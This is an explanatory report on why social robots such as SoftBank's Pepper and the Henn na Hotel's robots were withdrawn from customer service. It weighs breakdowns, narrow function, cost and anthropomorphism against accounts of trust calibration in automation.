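# Why customer-facing social robots were withdrawn, and what this shows about how far users trust machines

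## Social robots in customer service and the meaning of calibrated trust

Social robots are built to deal with people through speech, gesture or facial expression. From about 2014, shops, banks, hotels and care homes used them to greet visitors, answer simple questions and draw people in from the street. The robots did almost no physical work. Many of these businesses later withdrew them. Possible reasons include loss of trust among customers, rent, staff time and the makers' own difficulties. Telling these apart requires a fairly exact idea of what trust in a machine is.

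### Pepper

The best-known of these robots is Pepper, which the Japanese telecoms group SoftBank developed with the French robot maker Aldebaran. At Pepper's launch, SoftBank (2014) said it was 121 centimetres tall and weighed 28 kilograms. It has a head, two arms, a wheeled base and a 10.1-inch touch screen on its chest. It also has cameras, four microphones, a depth sensor and a battery meant to last a working day.

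Pandey and Gelin, two engineers at SoftBank Robotics, explain Pepper's design in *A Mass-Produced Sociable Humanoid Robot* (2018). User research had suggested that people wanted a robot taller than NAO, Aldebaran's earlier 58-centimetre model, but no taller than an average person sitting in a chair. Pepper's hip joint lets it bow, and its hands can gesture, but the designers saved money by not making them fit for heavy handling. They also chose a childlike, androgynous voice, partly to keep expectations realistic. However, Pepper also runs software called Autonomous Life, which keeps it visibly active so that it seems to be alive and have a personality. This works against the aim of keeping expectations realistic because it invites anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as understanding or intention to something that is not human.

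SoftBank first wanted Pepper for its own phone shops, to reduce the staff's workload and attract customers. The business version, Pepper for Biz, came with ready-made applications for office reception and for approaching potential customers, and SoftBank rented it out for 55,000 yen a month (SoftBank, 2015). By 2018, according to Pandey and Gelin, businesses were using about 3,000 Peppers, in places including sushi bars, clothing stores and Nespresso boutiques.

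The launch statement promised that people could talk with Pepper "just like they would with friends and family". In practice, a developer listed the words and phrases the robot should react to, sorted them by topic and attached replies. Sievers and Möller (2024), in *Get it right*, programmed a Pepper to advise visitors to a public office, and report that it can spot a word from its list but has no general speech recognition. The simpler of its two built-in functions mostly caught a keyword only when the speaker said it on its own, while the other could usually pick it out of a longer sentence. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Does ChatGPT and Whisper Make Humanoid Robots More Relatable?*, point out that users who want more detail or a clarification soon reach the limits of the script. They instead connected a Pepper to OpenAI's speech recogniser and a GPT-3.5 language model, and all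 15 of their test users rated the result good or excellent. Peppers that look the same can therefore have very different abilities, and a customer cannot see which software a robot is running.

Mishra, Arroyo Romero and colleagues (2023) tested the standard Pepper robot in their laboratory for *An Exploration of the Pepper Robot's Capabilities*. It coped with most accents, and they call its speech recognition reasonably acceptable. But the same conversation drew different responses at different times, and sometimes none, and several people talking at once confused the robot. Its navigation was worse. When told to drive to a point four metres away, past a chair, using its first map of the room, Pepper missed by half a metre in one attempt and 0.6 metres in another, and in a third it went up to a pole and came back. These were small trials using the team's own scripts, with no overall success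 rate for speech, so they show what kinds of error to expect in a shop but not how often they would occur.

SoftBank had also advertised Pepper as the first personal robot that reads emotions. Developers at the German IT company inovex tested this on 19 people and five expressions (happy, sad, neutral, surprised and angry). Pepper did well on posed photographs from a research database. On spontaneous expressions it was right almost 60 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for random guessing. *Affective Robots* (2018), the paper on this experiment, recommends spontaneous reactions as the most meaningful test, so the 60 percent result is the more relevant one, but it was measured in constant light and at a fixed distance. Anger and sadness were the hardest expressions to identify across all the systems tested, a serious weakness in a shop, where staff most need to notice annoyed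 customers. Researchers who have since worked with the feature rate it lower than inovex did. *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) says such built-in recognition works only partially, and with posed expressions. *EmoACT* (2025), which presents a system for giving Pepper emotional behaviour of its own, also considers the robot's detection too weak for accurate estimates.

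### Trust and reliance

Research on trust in machines predates shop robots and developed through studies of autopilots, ships and factory controls. The standard review, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a human or a machine. For customer service, it is more useful to define trust slightly more narrowly, as a user's expectation that the machine will do what is needed when the user has something to lose if it fails. Researchers can express this expectation as a number and compare it with the machine's record. A child who asks Pepper to dance has nothing to lose, so the child's delight is little evidence of trust.

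Reliance means acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See strictly distinguish reliance from trust. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, because workload, self-confidence, time and effort also affect it. A person may trust a machine and intend to use it, but find that switching it on takes longer than doing the job by hand.

The usual terms for inappropriate reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which defines misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Workers in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. In a shop, misuse means acting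 on a machine's output when it is wrong and the user should have checked or refused it, and disuse means passing over a machine that would have helped.

Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which managers and designers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. This category fits customer service fairly well, because customers find a robot in place of the receptionist without the training that pilots get on an autopilot.

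### Calibration as a difference

Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the machine's actual reliability. If both are on the same scale, it comes down to a subtraction:

calibration error = trust − reliability

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a robot in a department store answers 55 questions in 100 correctly. A customer who expects 90 correct answers overestimates it by 35. This is overtrust, and the customer follows the robot's directions without checking them, although 45 in 100 are wrong. A customer who expects 20 underestimates it by 35. This is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, and the customer walks past the robot and misses the 55 correct answers in 100 it would have given.

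The harm the error does depends on the stakes. Suppose asking the robot takes one minute and queuing for a member of staff takes ten. After a wrong answer, the customer loses time on a detour and still has to queue. The table gives the total time each customer expects to spend when asking the robot first, for a short detour and a long one. Asking first is worth it only if the total is below ten minutes.

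| Correct answers expected in 100 | Calibration error | Expected time, 5-minute detour | Expected time, 30-minute detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | +35 | 2.5 min | 5 min |
| 55 | 0 | 7.75 min | 19 min |
| 20 | −35 | 13 min | 33 min |

The middle row shows the robot's true accuracy. With a short detour, asking the robot is the better choice, and the customer who expects 20 wrongly joins the queue. With a long detour, the queue is better, and the customer who expects 90 wrongly asks the robot, spending 19 minutes on average instead of ten. The trusting customer still chooses correctly when an error wastes little time, and the suspicious one when it wastes a lot, but only by luck.

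Kraus (2019), writing on automated driving, describes calibrated trust in a common way, as an exact match with the system's performance, reflected in the absence of both misuse and disuse. Such a match should lead to good decisions, but good decisions don't prove that trust is well calibrated, because a person with badly calibrated trust can still decide well if the stakes happen to favor the choice they make.

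Averages can also hide miscalibration. The two customers expect 90 and 20, and the mean is exactly 55. A survey that reported only the mean would make the store's visitors look perfectly calibrated, although neither of them is.

Lee and See add two further properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Imagine three robots that answer 20, 55 and 90 questions in 100 correctly, and a user who expects 50, 55 and 60. This user is right about the middle robot but greatly underestimates how much the other two differ. Specificity is how closely trust matches particular parts of the machine and particular moments. A robot might get 95 in 100 questions about opening hours right but only 15 in 100 about returning goods. If customers ask about both equally often, its overall score is 55, so someone who expects 55 for everything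 has calibrated trust overall but is wrong about each topic. Lee and See call this low functional specificity. Pepper made this mistake easy. A customer who had just had a fluent greeting in a strong accent might reasonably have followed the robot across the shop, although driving to a given spot was among the things it did worst. Temporal specificity applies the same idea to time and circumstances. Given what Mishra and colleagues saw when several people spoke at once, a customer should expect less of Pepper on a crowded Saturday than on a quiet Tuesday.

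Calibrating trust is hard for someone who meets the robot for two minutes. Lee and See note that people rely on general expectations when a situation is ambiguous, and that these expectations matter less as experience builds up. Most shop visitors never gain that experience. The *Project Report* (2024) on Pepper as an information provider in public offices describes great uncertainty about what the robot can do, and frequent communication problems. It attributes these problems partly to the robot's limited vocabulary and partly to people not knowing how to address a robot.

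### What users report, what they do, and what the operator decides

Discussions of failed robots often conflate people's questionnaire answers, their behavior around the robot, and the operator's decision to keep or return it, although any of these can change without the others.

Sievers and Möller cite a survey by the Technical University of Darmstadt in which most respondents would accept robots in a variety of service settings. More than 80 percent nevertheless preferred a human for sensitive matters such as complex financial advice, and more than 80 percent believed that robots can show feelings. These attitudes do not show whether a respondent would act on a robot's answer, and attitudes can even contradict behavior. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation, then had them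 monitor an automated system. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4 percent of its failures and those with low scores only 18.7 percent, the reverse of what one would expect. This is a single condition in a single experiment, but it is still a reason to be wary of inferring overreliance from a questionnaire.

Behaviour is better evidence of reliance, provided it involves some risk. SoftBank advertises Pepper as 1.8 times as effective as shop staff at getting passers-by to stop, a figure from its own campaigns. Passers-by risk nothing by stopping to look at a robot, so the figure measures attention, which a shop may well want to pay for. It would be the same if nobody believed what the robot said.

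Ignoring the robot is just as hard to interpret. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists several reasons why operators, meaning the people at the controls rather than businesses, use automation inappropriately. For example, they may not realise they can choose between the machine and the manual method, or they may misjudge how useful each would be. In the long detour case above, a customer with perfectly accurate trust also walks past the robot and joins the queue. An observer on the shop floor could not distinguish that customer from one who thinks the robot is useless.

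Customers' trust affects the operator's decision to keep a robot only indirectly, by changing what customers do. The operator weighs the price of the robot against the extra customers it brings, the staff time it saves or takes up, and the trouble of repairs. A three-year contract for Pepper came to 1.98 million yen before tax, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. *SoftBank's robotics ambitions short circuit as Pepper loses power* (Nussey, 2021), a Reuters report on the robot's decline after production stopped in 2020, mentions frequent breakdowns and lessees who returned the machine when the lease ended. It also quotes an analyst who saw very little in Pepper that an iPad could not do. That complaint is about usefulness, and it would hold even if every customer had known precisely what Pepper could do.

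Visitors to the invented store might all come to expect exactly 55 correct answers in 100. Their trust would be calibrated, but the manager might still decide that a robot with that accuracy is not worth 55,000 yen a month. Another manager might keep a robot that visitors trust far too much, because it draws a crowd. A withdrawal therefore reflects a judgement about whether the robot was worth having. To use it as evidence about trust, one would also need to know what customers expected of the robot while it was in use, how often it was right, and whether they acted on its answers.

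## What happened to the robots, and the reasons operators gave

Operators published almost no evidence of that kind. The record is mainly what managers told journalists, sometimes years after the robot was withdrawn, plus a survey of companies, an academic study of a hotel chain and two 2025 research papers on robots in public places. A reason counts as documented if the operator or its staff gave it, and as inferred if an outside reporter, analyst or researcher worked it out.

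### Pepper in a bank, a care home and a funeral business

Most of the well-known stories about Pepper come from a single article, The Wall Street Journal's *Humanoid Robot Keeps Getting Fired From His Jobs* (2021). In one, the bank Mizuho introduced Pepper to reporters as an employee at a ceremony in 2015. The robot stood in the lobby with a staff card round its neck and recommended financial products. A Mizuho spokeswoman confirmed that it was gone by 2021 but declined to elaborate, so any explanation of the bank's decision is a guess.

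In 2016 Ittokai, which runs nursing homes in the Tokyo area, brought in three Peppers to lead elderly residents in singing and exercises. Each cost about $900 a month, or roughly $97,000 for all three over the three years before Ittokai gave them up. Masataka Iida, an executive there, gave several reasons without ranking them. He said the novelty excited people early on but they lost interest sooner than expected. Pepper also knew only a limited set of exercise moves, and mechanical errors sometimes stopped it in the middle of a shift.

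Three years is also the length of Pepper's standard business contract, so Ittokai may have let the contract run out, though nobody has confirmed this. An operator tied to a three-year contract may keep a robot until the contract ends whether or not anyone still wants it, so the length of a robot's stay is a poor measure of satisfaction.

The third operator, Nissei Eco, is a plastics manufacturer that also runs a funeral business. It dressed a Pepper in a Buddhist priest's robes and programmed it to chant the scriptures of different sects, which seemed a cheap way to provide a reading. But the robot kept breaking down in rehearsals. Osamu Funaki, who managed the funeral business, feared that it might stop working during a real service, which he said would be "such a disaster". The company ended the lease and returned the robot.

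Of all the Pepper stories, this one comes closest to a loss of trust in the strict sense. Funaki had a lot to lose if the robot failed, and he no longer expected it to do what he needed. But he was the operator, and the breakdowns he described happened in rehearsal, so they don't show what mourners thought. His distrust also seems justified, since a robot that keeps stopping in rehearsal will probably stop at a funeral too.

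The Journal's only detailed account from a user is about a Pepper in a private home. Tsutsumu Ishikawa, a technology journalist, spent at least $9,000 on the robot over three years. He said it could not recognise his family or hold a proper conversation, and when it came back from a repair it greeted him with "Nice to meet you!" He returned it in 2018.

Besides these anecdotes, there is one survey. *Whiz robot from SoftBank arrives as Pepper renewals lag* (Whitton, 2018), an article in The Robot Report, gives the results of a Nikkei poll of companies whose three-year Pepper contracts had begun in October 2015. Of 27 companies, 23 did not plan to renew and four (15 percent) did. If the 27 were a random sample of Pepper's business customers, the true share planning to renew could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 32 percent. Even at the top of that range, about two in three did not plan to renew.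 However, the article does not explain how Nikkei chose the companies, and those that planned not to renew may not all have returned their robots.

One executive explained that "the boom has gone". Whitton adds that Pepper is expensive, takes up space in the lobby and does little that cheap human labour or a web service could not do. It is unclear whether the companies gave these reasons or Whitton supplied them. Later retellings have also misreported the survey. Demaitre (2025), in *Aldebaran, maker of Pepper and Nao robots, put in receivership*, dates the 15 percent to 2015, which would mean companies turned against Pepper almost as soon as it arrived.

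### The end of production and of Aldebaran

SoftBank stopped making Pepper in 2020. Nussey made this public in June 2021 in *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production*, citing internal documents and three unnamed sources. SoftBank was also planning to cut about half of its 330 robotics jobs in France, and had already cut half the staff of its smaller sales operations in the United States and Britain. In a longer report the next month, Nussey wrote that unsold robots had piled up before production stopped, and that sales had fallen below 100 units in some months.

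Publicly, however, a SoftBank spokesperson said, "There is absolutely no change to our Pepper business," according to The Star's *Japan’s SoftBank says Pepper robot remains ‘alive’ and well* (2021). Both accounts can be true, because a company can go on selling and renting robots it has already built. According to minutes of an internal meeting, SoftBank would stop selling new Peppers by 2023 at the latest and then sell refurbished ones. SoftBank disputed the minutes, and its robotics marketing chief said it would still be selling Pepper in five years. An undated page on SoftBank's website, written after the pandemic began, describes the robot as still in use, mainly in medical settings, shops and homes for the elderly.

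SoftBank had bought the French side of the business, Aldebaran, in 2012 for $100 million, and Nussey's sources said poor relations between Paris and Tokyo had hurt Pepper's development. In 2022 the German company United Robotics Group took over the French business and restored the Aldebaran name. It stopped funding Aldebaran in 2024, after an annual operating loss of about $29 million. Aldebaran reportedly filed for bankruptcy in February 2025. Two possible buyers dropped out, and in June a judicial panel put the company into receivership.

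Maxvision came forward as a buyer the next month. The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025) describes it as a Shenzhen company that had specialised in biometric authentication and video identification for security. Maxvision promised to set up a French subsidiary, keep the original teams and product lines, and invest particularly in education and healthcare uses.

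The dates mostly rule out the maker's collapse as a reason for the withdrawals. The companies in the Nikkei survey were making their plans in 2018, and Ittokai's three years ended in about 2019, both before production stopped and long before the bankruptcy. Losing customers probably helped to bring down the maker. The quarrels between Paris and Tokyo began earlier and may have contributed indirectly to the withdrawals, because if they slowed development, they are part of the reason Pepper could do so little. The evidence for this comes from unnamed insiders, who did not identify any function that Pepper lacked because of the quarrels. For operators who still own a Pepper, age is a more immediate problem. By 2021 the batteries were decaying, and the chest tablet ran an old version of Android without current security updates.

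The number of Peppers is also in dispute. One of Nussey's unnamed sources said 27,000 were made, while Aldebaran reported about 17,000 sold, according to Demaitre. SoftBank placed many units in its own phone shops, rented others to businesses and, in 2021, had fewer than 2,000 left. If the company did not count rented robots and those in its own shops as sales, they could account for much of the 10,000 gap. No source has reconciled the figures, however, and neither measures how many Peppers ever worked in front of customers. The best available figure for Peppers in businesses is the 3,000 or so that SoftBank's own engineers gave in 2018.

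### The Henn na Hotel

The first Henn na Hotel opened in 2015 at a theme park in Sasebo, Nagasaki Prefecture. Its owner was the travel group HIS, whose founder, Hideo Sawada, wanted robot hotels to be the most efficient in the world and originally planned to open up to 100 in five years. Cuthbertson (2019), in *Japan robot hotel fires most of its 'annoying' robotic staff*, counts 243 robots at the hotel, including a velociraptor receptionist, an automated gardener and a one-armed claw that handled left luggage.

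In January 2019 newspapers reported that the hotel had removed more than half of its robots. Most of the reports repeated one guest's complaint about Churi, a small talking assistant in the bedrooms. He said it mistook his snoring for a command and kept waking him to ask him to repeat it.

*Are these the first robot redundancies?* (Harrington) reports the chain's own explanation. A spokesman for the theme park said the main aim was productivity, and that too many robots had turned out to be a burden on the staff. The hotel had audited its robots and was keeping the most efficient ones, such as those that sorted luggage behind the scenes. The spokesman also said that much of the reduction came from removing Churi, which had stood in every room. The total of more than 120 robots removed therefore overstates how many different jobs robots failed at.

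Another official, Tatsuya Fukuda, spoke to the South China Morning Post. According to its article *AI fail*, the front-desk robots could not answer guests' questions about local attractions or how to get to the airport, and a member of staff had to be on hand whenever a guest's passport needed registering. The luggage robots could not reach every room in some hotels and broke down when they got wet, while Churi had trouble understanding accents. The passport problem shows most clearly how a robot can add work, because a receptionist standing by for it cannot do anything else.

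In *ロボットホテルの可能性と課題*, a Japanese study of the potential and problems of robot hotels, Kodama (2020) reports that the chain stopped using 16 kinds of robot, including porters and concierges. The porters had trouble passing one another in the corridors. Kodama attributes the withdrawal to guests' complaints, whereas the spokesman cited the burden on staff. These reasons are compatible, since guests who can't get an answer from a robot will ask staff instead.

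The hotels had few staff. Seven employees ran the 100 rooms at the branch near Tokyo Bay, and ten ran the 200 at Haneda. They looked after guests, accounts, equipment and room prices, and filled in for the robots. Kodama points out that so small a team has little spare capacity when something breaks, and that charging and maintaining the robots also takes staff time. Guests got little of the saving on wages. Most rooms cost between 20,000 and 40,000 yen, about as much as a room in a full-service city hotel, which Kodama attributes to the cost of developing the robots.

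Kodama's description of checking in at the first hotel also shows how little the robot receptionists did. The velociraptor welcomed the guest and told them to write their details on a paper form, then go to a machine at the side. The guest typed their name on its touch screen, and the machine, of a kind other hotels also use, issued a key card.

The chain replaced many of the robots it removed, and it was installing new ones while newspapers were reporting the removals. It replaced every Churi with RoBoHoN, a small talking humanoid made by Sharp. MCPC, a Japanese mobile-computing consortium, describes three Henn na hotels that opened with RoBoHoNs in February and March 2019. At one in Osaka, 19 of them danced on a stage every hour from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. Another hotel put one in each of 15 rooms, and the Kyoto branch had three at the front desk. At the front desks in Kyoto and the Osaka hotel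 with the dancing robots, guests could choose a topic on a connected tablet in any of four languages, so the robot did not have to understand their accents.

The chain has since grown to 20 hotels in Japan and one each in Seoul and New York, according to Tokyo Updates' *Travel Tech Tokyo*, an undated article on the Tokyo government's website. At the Asakusa Tawaramachi branch in Tokyo, the reception is unstaffed and holograms of dinosaurs, samurai and ninjas greet guests. The manager, Ito Fumiki, says robots were always meant both to reduce labour costs and to make the hotel stand out. If a terminal handles check-in, a hologram can make the hotel stand out as well as a mechanical dinosaur can, without joints that need repair.

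Mechanical receptionists have not disappeared, although the South China Morning Post called the robot dinosaurs a thing of the past. *The hotels hiring robots to cut their wage bills* (Mark, 2026), a repost of a Telegraph article, describes talking velociraptors and robots resembling Japanese women at a Henn na hotel in Tokyo. Human "stagehands" still deal with mishaps, tidy the bedrooms and water the plants. The hotel's bosses have claimed that robots could eventually save 75 percent of labour costs.

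### Fabio in Edinburgh

A robot called Fabio worked for a week in an Edinburgh branch of Margiotta, a family-owned grocery chain. Oliver Lemon, a robotics professor at Heriot-Watt University, had agreed to put it there while the BBC filmed it for the series *Six Robots & Us*. Fabio offered free samples and told shoppers about the products. In the programme, the family moved it to menial tasks and finally announced that they had sacked it. In early 2018, the media reported that a shop had fired its robot.

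Lemon says in Axios that "'Fired' is not what happened." *What really happened to Fabio the robot* attributes the story that Fabio was fired to somebody's idea of a humorous angle. Fabio does not belong in a count of robots that operators gave up on, because it was part of a one-week experiment that ended after a week.

Luisa Margiotta, the shop's marketing manager, told The Herald that customers seemed to enjoy engaging with Fabio. But the shop had a real complaint, because Fabio could not lead customers to a product and gave only a general location, such as "cheese is in the fridges". That answer would count as correct in a test of accuracy, but a shopper whose trust in Fabio was perfectly calibrated could still fail to find the product.

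Lemon remembered the staff's reaction more warmly. He said they found it helpful to have a robot handle the boring questions customers kept asking, and that one of them cried when his team packed it up. Their accounts may differ because Lemon had built the robot, while Margiotta had a shop to run. A week was too short to show whether the robot saved anyone any work.

### Sorting the reasons

Staff and managers can also stop a robot before it meets any customers. This rarely comes up in accounts of Pepper and Henn na, but researchers have documented it at two sites in Scotland. *Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to install Furhat, a talking robot head, in a university's student services centre, where it would answer common questions from newly arrived international students in several languages. The researchers sat with the support officers to learn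 what students asked, and agreed on a start in January 2024. Shortly before then, new managers took over and cancelled the project.

Reviving the study took several months. The team showed the managers and staff videos of the robot and every dialogue it might have, and explained that the study needed only a table from the centre. This won their full support, and the study went ahead just before the 2024/25 academic year.

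At a charity for refugees and asylum seekers, the staff also refused the robot at first, mostly because they had never seen it and could not imagine how their drop-in service would run with it there. After a demonstration they were more positive, but still preferred to have it in the lounge. One manager suggested using it to enrol people in English courses, but the staff were reluctant to give it access to their database and the colleges did not cooperate. The final plan was for the robot to explain how to use a bike-rental app. The robot had not yet served any visitors, so their trust played no part in either refusal.

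The table below adds these two sites to the earlier cases. It also has a row for fading interest, a reason Ittokai gave that is neither a machine fault nor a cost.

| Reason | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns | Nissei Eco's rehearsals; Ittokai's mid-shift stops; Henn na's wet luggage robots | Pepper's sales in general, from unnamed sources in Nussey |
| Narrow function | Ittokai's few exercises; Henn na's front desk; Fabio's directions | An analyst's comparison of Pepper with an iPad |
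| Cheaper substitutes | No named operator | Web services and cheap labour, from Whitton; smart speakers and phone assistants, from The Wall Street Journal |
| Extra work for staff | Henn na's spokesman; staff on hand for passports | Charging and upkeep, from Kodama |
| Objections from staff or managers | Both Scottish sites, before launch | None in the Pepper or Henn na cases |
| The maker's troubles | No named operator | Slow development; ageing batteries and tablets |
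| Fading interest | Ittokai; one executive in the Nikkei survey | None needed |

Breakdowns and narrow function are the best-supported reasons for the withdrawals, because people who ran the robots described particular failures. Cheaper substitutes are also a plausible reason, but the evidence comes almost entirely from people who did not run the robots. The Journal cites industry watchers who say smart speakers and phone assistants do many of Pepper's jobs more reliably and at lower cost, but no named operator described replacing a Pepper with one. The roboticist Takayuki Furuta, also an outsider, blamed the expectations raised by Pepper's human shape.

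None of these operators reported how often customers believed the robot or acted on what it told them. The reasons they gave were about what the robot did, what it cost and how much help it needed.

### What a robot has to save

A simple sum shows how demanding the cost side is. Suppose a robot costs $900 a month, which is about what Ittokai paid for each Pepper, and an hour of staff time costs $15, an assumed figure. Then $900 buys 60 hours of work, so the robot has to free 60 staff hours a month, or two hours a day, to pay for itself. Any time that staff spend helping it comes on top:

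hours to save each month = monthly cost ÷ hourly staff cost + hours spent helping the robot

If staff spend half an hour a day charging the robot, restarting it and helping confused customers, it has to save 75 hours of work a month, or two and a half hours a day. Ittokai's three Peppers had to save a total of 180 hours a month, which is more than a full-time job, not counting the time staff spent helping them. Yet if a care worker had to stay in the room while the robot led the exercises, the session saved hardly any time, even when nothing broke.

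How much staff time a question-answering robot saves depends on its accuracy. Each correct answer is assumed to save a member of staff a two-minute conversation. The table uses the invented store robot, which answers 55 questions in 100 correctly, and leaves out charging and repairs.

| How the robot performs | Questions a day needed to cover $900 a month |
|---|---|
| Every answer is right | 60 |
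| 55 in 100 are right, and a wrong answer costs staff no extra time | 109 |
| 55 in 100 are right, and each wrong answer costs staff one extra minute | 185 |

Over a ten-hour day, 185 questions means one roughly every three minutes. Few lobbies are that busy, and busy lobbies are where Pepper had the most trouble picking up speech. A tablet that cost $30 a month would have to save only two hours a month, rather than two hours a day, so even a robot that works compares badly with an iPad.

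Wages matter just as much. To cover its cost, the $900-a-month robot needs to save 30 hours of work a month where wages are $30 an hour, and 120 hours where they are $7.50. In *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2025), a manager in Dubai says robots do well in places such as Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong because labour is scarce or expensive there, whereas Dubai has enough hospitality workers. Rising wages can also make a rejected robot worth reconsidering. In Mark's article, a veteran hotel executive says labour costs in Europe and the United States are the main reason the industry is reconsidering automation.

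This calculation leaves out the customers a robot attracts. A robot that brings in enough extra trade can cover its cost without saving any work, and Mizuho did attract reporters to its lobby. But this benefit is likely to be largest at the start, while the operator pays every month for three years.

### Robots that stayed

Failures are more newsworthy than robots that keep working, so the famous cases are a biased sample. For example, if 100 shops rent a robot and 30 keep it, the true removal rate is 70 percent. But if newspapers cover 10 of the removals and only one of the robots that stay, 10 of the 11 stories, or 91 percent, are about removals. The bias persists online. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, reproduces the Journal's article on Pepper, but nobody has a reason to file a report about a robot that greets visitors for seven years without trouble.

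Launches also get press coverage. Mizuho held a ceremony when Pepper arrived but declined to give details after it was gone. The press therefore misses robots that were quietly removed as well as those that quietly succeeded, so the true removal rate could be higher or lower than its coverage suggests.

The Journal did list some jobs that Pepper still had in 2021. It taught children, took temperatures in hospitals, entertained diners at a Pepper-themed café in Tokyo and worked as a concierge in hotels that housed Covid-19 patients. This list is biased toward successes, because much of it comes from SoftBank, whose baseball team also used 100 Peppers as cheerleaders. The Covid hotels are the most informative example, because staff there were trying to keep their distance from the guests, which gave a robot an advantage over even a cheap and capable receptionist.

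The Dubai study is better evidence that some deployments last. Aymerich-Franch and colleagues interviewed ten people who had overseen social robots in organisations including a hospital, an airport business, a library and public transport. The robots included Pepper, and deployments ranged from two days to more than seven years, with the longest still running. The short ones were typically pilots or campaigns, such as a robot that gave out gifts in a shopping mall for a national holiday. Like Fabio's week in Edinburgh, these ended because they were planned as temporary. At the Expo 2020 world's fair, more than a hundred robots worked for six months.

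Seven years is more than twice as long as Pepper's standard contract, so at least one organisation kept using robots long after most of the Japanese companies planned to stop. But readers can't calculate a survival rate from the study, because the researchers give only the range of durations, without saying how many deployments lasted for years. They also found their interviewees partly through press releases, which favours organisations that were proud of their robots, and they were themselves deploying robots in Dubai.

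The interviews give some idea of what keeps a robot in use. Nine of the ten managers considered providing information a relevant task, eight chose guiding people, and only three chose entertainment. Several warned that excitement fades when a robot cannot tell customers what they need to know. This fits Ittokai's account, although the managers were partly predicting how customers would react to future robots.

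One organisation used the same delivery robot at the Expo and in a residential district. At the Expo, visitors kept playing with it and blocking its path, and stopping the robot until they got bored worked best. In the residential district, where it delivered for a year and a half, people played with it less and understood that it was providing a service. The manager who described both deployments called the second a real experience of delivery, "not an experiment".

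Some robots last because a person does the talking. *My robot concierge* (Gross, 2026) describes a visit to Avatar Robot Café DAWN in Tokyo, where two baristas work through a robot. One is a former competitive barista with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, and she brews coffee and chats with travellers by remote control. A café like this avoids the scripted conversation that limited Pepper. It doesn't save the business any wages, and its reason for using robots is that they let her work.

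Customer service remains a small part of the robot market, even in Japan. Nikkei Research polled companies there for Reuters in May 2026, and 220 replied. According to Aaj TV's *One in three Japan firms using or considering AI robots*, about 4 percent were using AI robots, another 5 percent planned to, and 25 percent were considering it. Of the companies in these three groups, 71 percent chose manufacturing as a use and 11 percent, or about eight companies, chose customer-facing services. The poll covers AI robots of every kind and does not follow the same firms over time, so it cannot show how many had tried a greeting robot and returned it.

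## How a human shape raises expectations

Takayuki Furuta, who heads a robotics centre at the Chiba Institute of Technology, told The Wall Street Journal that because Pepper is shaped like a person, "people expect the intelligence of a human". He said its technology fell as far short of that as a toy car does of a real one. Operators' complaints about Pepper's limited abilities support his claim that the robot fell short, but his claim that its shape raised expectations is about psychology and needs separate evidence.

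### From a face to a failed request

Suppose a customer walks into a department store and sees a robot by the door. It has eyes, and it turns its head towards her when she speaks. A short program that locates sounds and faces can produce that movement, but in a person it is a sign of listening, so she assumes the robot is listening too. It greets her in a full sentence, so she concludes that it understands full sentences. She explains, as she would to a shop assistant, that she bought her shoes yesterday, they pinch, and she has lost the receipt. The robot's script contains the word "shoes", so it tells her that shoes are on the second floor.

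A shop assistant who gave that answer would seem stupid or rude, but if a search box gave it, most people would shrug and type "returns". The robot's human shape leads the customer to talk to it as if it were an assistant, so she makes a request it can't handle and then judges the failure as she would a person's.

She might also believe the answer and take the escalator. Schramm, Dufault and Young (2020), in *Warning*, point out that when a robot seems more capable than it is, people who notice its limits are disappointed, and people who miss them trust it too much. The outcome probably depends on how quickly the error comes to light. A customer standing among the shoe racks soon realises she is in the wrong place, but if the robot gives her the wrong deadline for returns, she may not find out for weeks.

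### The three-factor theory

The standard account of why people see human traits in things is Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's *On seeing human* (2007). It gives three causes for why anthropomorphism varies so much.

One reason people expect human abilities from a machine is what one theory of anthropomorphism calls elicited agent knowledge. People know far more about humans than about any other kind of agent, and they use this knowledge whenever something brings it to mind. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley says that giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough, and Pepper has both. One human feature also brings others to mind, so a greeting from a robot can make a customer expect it to understand a problem with a lost receipt.

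Effectance motivation is the wish to explain and predict what something will do. Treating a machine as a person with intentions is a quick way to make sense of it, so people presumably do this more when they strongly want an explanation. Pepper's varying responses to the same conversation may therefore have made it seem more like a person.

The third cause, sociality motivation, is the desire for company. The theory predicts that people who lack social connection will anthropomorphise more, which could matter in a care home.

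Blut, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision*, apply the theory to customers. They reason that people who are anxious about computers have a stronger need to feel in control, and that people who miss dealing with human staff will look for a substitute, so both groups should see a service robot as more human. If so, the customers who most want a human receptionist are also the most likely to treat the robot as one. The effect of experience with robots is less clear, because some of the studies they review link it to more anthropomorphism, some to less and some to neither.

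### The adaptation gap

The theory explains where high expectations come from, but not what happens when the machine fails to meet them. Komatsu and Yamada, in *Adaptation gap hypothesis* (2011), propose that the user's impression depends on a difference:

adaptation gap = perceived function − expected function

Expected function is how well users think the machine will do its job, and perceived function is how well they think it did after they have used it. The adaptation gap is perceived function minus expected function. The hypothesis predicts that most people will be disappointed and stop using the machine if the gap is negative, keep using it if the gap is positive, and regard it as a mere instrument if the gap is zero. If users judged the machine's performance accurately afterwards, the adaptation gap would be the calibration error with its sign reversed.

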